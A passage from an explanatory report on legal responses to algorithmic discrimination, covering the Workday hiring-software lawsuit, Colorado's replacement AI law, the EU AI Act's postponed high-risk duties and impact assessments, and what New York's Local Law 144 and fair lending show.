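The best-known lawsuit of this kind is against Workday, a California company whose software many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. Mobley and the other plaintiffs claim that the software discriminates against Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities.

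In 2024 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss the case against Workday, and in 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. On June 22, 2026, she rejected most of Workday's objections to the revised lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their work history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure for adding it.

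When a company asks a judge to dismiss a claim, the judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would break the law, so these rulings are not findings that Workday discriminated. Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools do not make hiring decisions, that it tests them rigorously, and that they consider only job qualifications. The last point does not fully answer the disability claim, because an employer may treat an unbroken work history as a qualification even when an applicant has a gap because of illness. The case was still pending on October 1, 2026, according to Mills.

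The lawsuit could matter even if Workday wins, because courts may still accept that a vendor can be liable. Vendors would then have a reason to look for discrimination before they sell a product. Local Law 144 places duties only on employers, although vendors build most of the tools and hold the data needed to test them.

### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users would also have had to write impact assessments. On May 14, 2026, before the law took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement without the duty of care.

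Colorado's new law, summarised in DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public services. Organisations must tell people before using the technology and, after an unfavourable decision, explain its role and offer meaningful human review. They must also keep records, and developers must give them documentation on training data, risks and limits. Existing discrimination law still applies, and courts will divide liability between developers and the organisations using their technology according to fault. The state's attorney general has sole power to enforce the new duties, but must usually give first-time offenders a chance to correct unintentional violations.

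An explanation and a human review would have helped the Dutch parents who could not find out why the benefits office suspected them. But these rights help only after a decision has gone against someone, and only if that person uses them. Reviewers may also repeat the software's mistakes. The law also exempts fraud prevention, so a model like Rotterdam's might fall outside it even though it covers public benefits. California's similar rules start on the same day but apply only when technology substantially replaces human decision-making.

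### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes broader duties at the design stage. It classes most systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. These rules were to take effect in August 2026, but the technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026, delayed the rules until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

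Some organisations will also have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe:

- how, how often and for how long they will use the system
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm it could do them
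- who will oversee it
- what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

Organisations that must write an impact assessment under the EU AI Act send the results to a regulator. Most private employers do not have to write one, even though hiring software counts as high-risk. The Act also does not set a level of expected harm at which an organisation must stop. Amsterdam could have answered every question in the assessment about its welfare model and still launched it. An assessment is more likely to make a difference where an organisation has never considered the questions, as seems to have been the case with complaints in the Dutch benefits office.

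Testing for bias can require data that European privacy law restricts. With some exceptions, the law forbids organisations to process information about a person's ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and alternatives such as synthetic or anonymised data would be inadequate. Developers must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Where an agency has never recorded such data, as in Amsterdam, a developer would first have to ask people for it or estimate it.

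### Judging duties that have barely begun

Colorado's duty of care never took effect, and Europe's high-risk duties are still a year away, so nobody yet knows whether either approach prevents discrimination or mainly produces paperwork. New York's experience is a poor guide to them because its law requires a statistic about a finished tool but no change to the tool, whatever the result. New York's record is better evidence against letting organisations decide whether a law applies to them.

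Fair lending is the closest example of a design-stage duty with a long record, because lenders usually test a new model before they use it. The contrast with New York suggests that inspections matter. But lenders have had decades to build their teams, and they know which of their borrowers repaid. Employers know much less about how well the people they rejected would have performed, so inspectors with the same powers might achieve less in hiring.

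Europe's delay gives regulators time to collect evidence. They could measure disparities in a sample of hiring, credit and benefit systems now and repeat the measurements after December 2027. Without figures from before the duties begin, they will struggle, as New York has, to learn whether the law made any difference.
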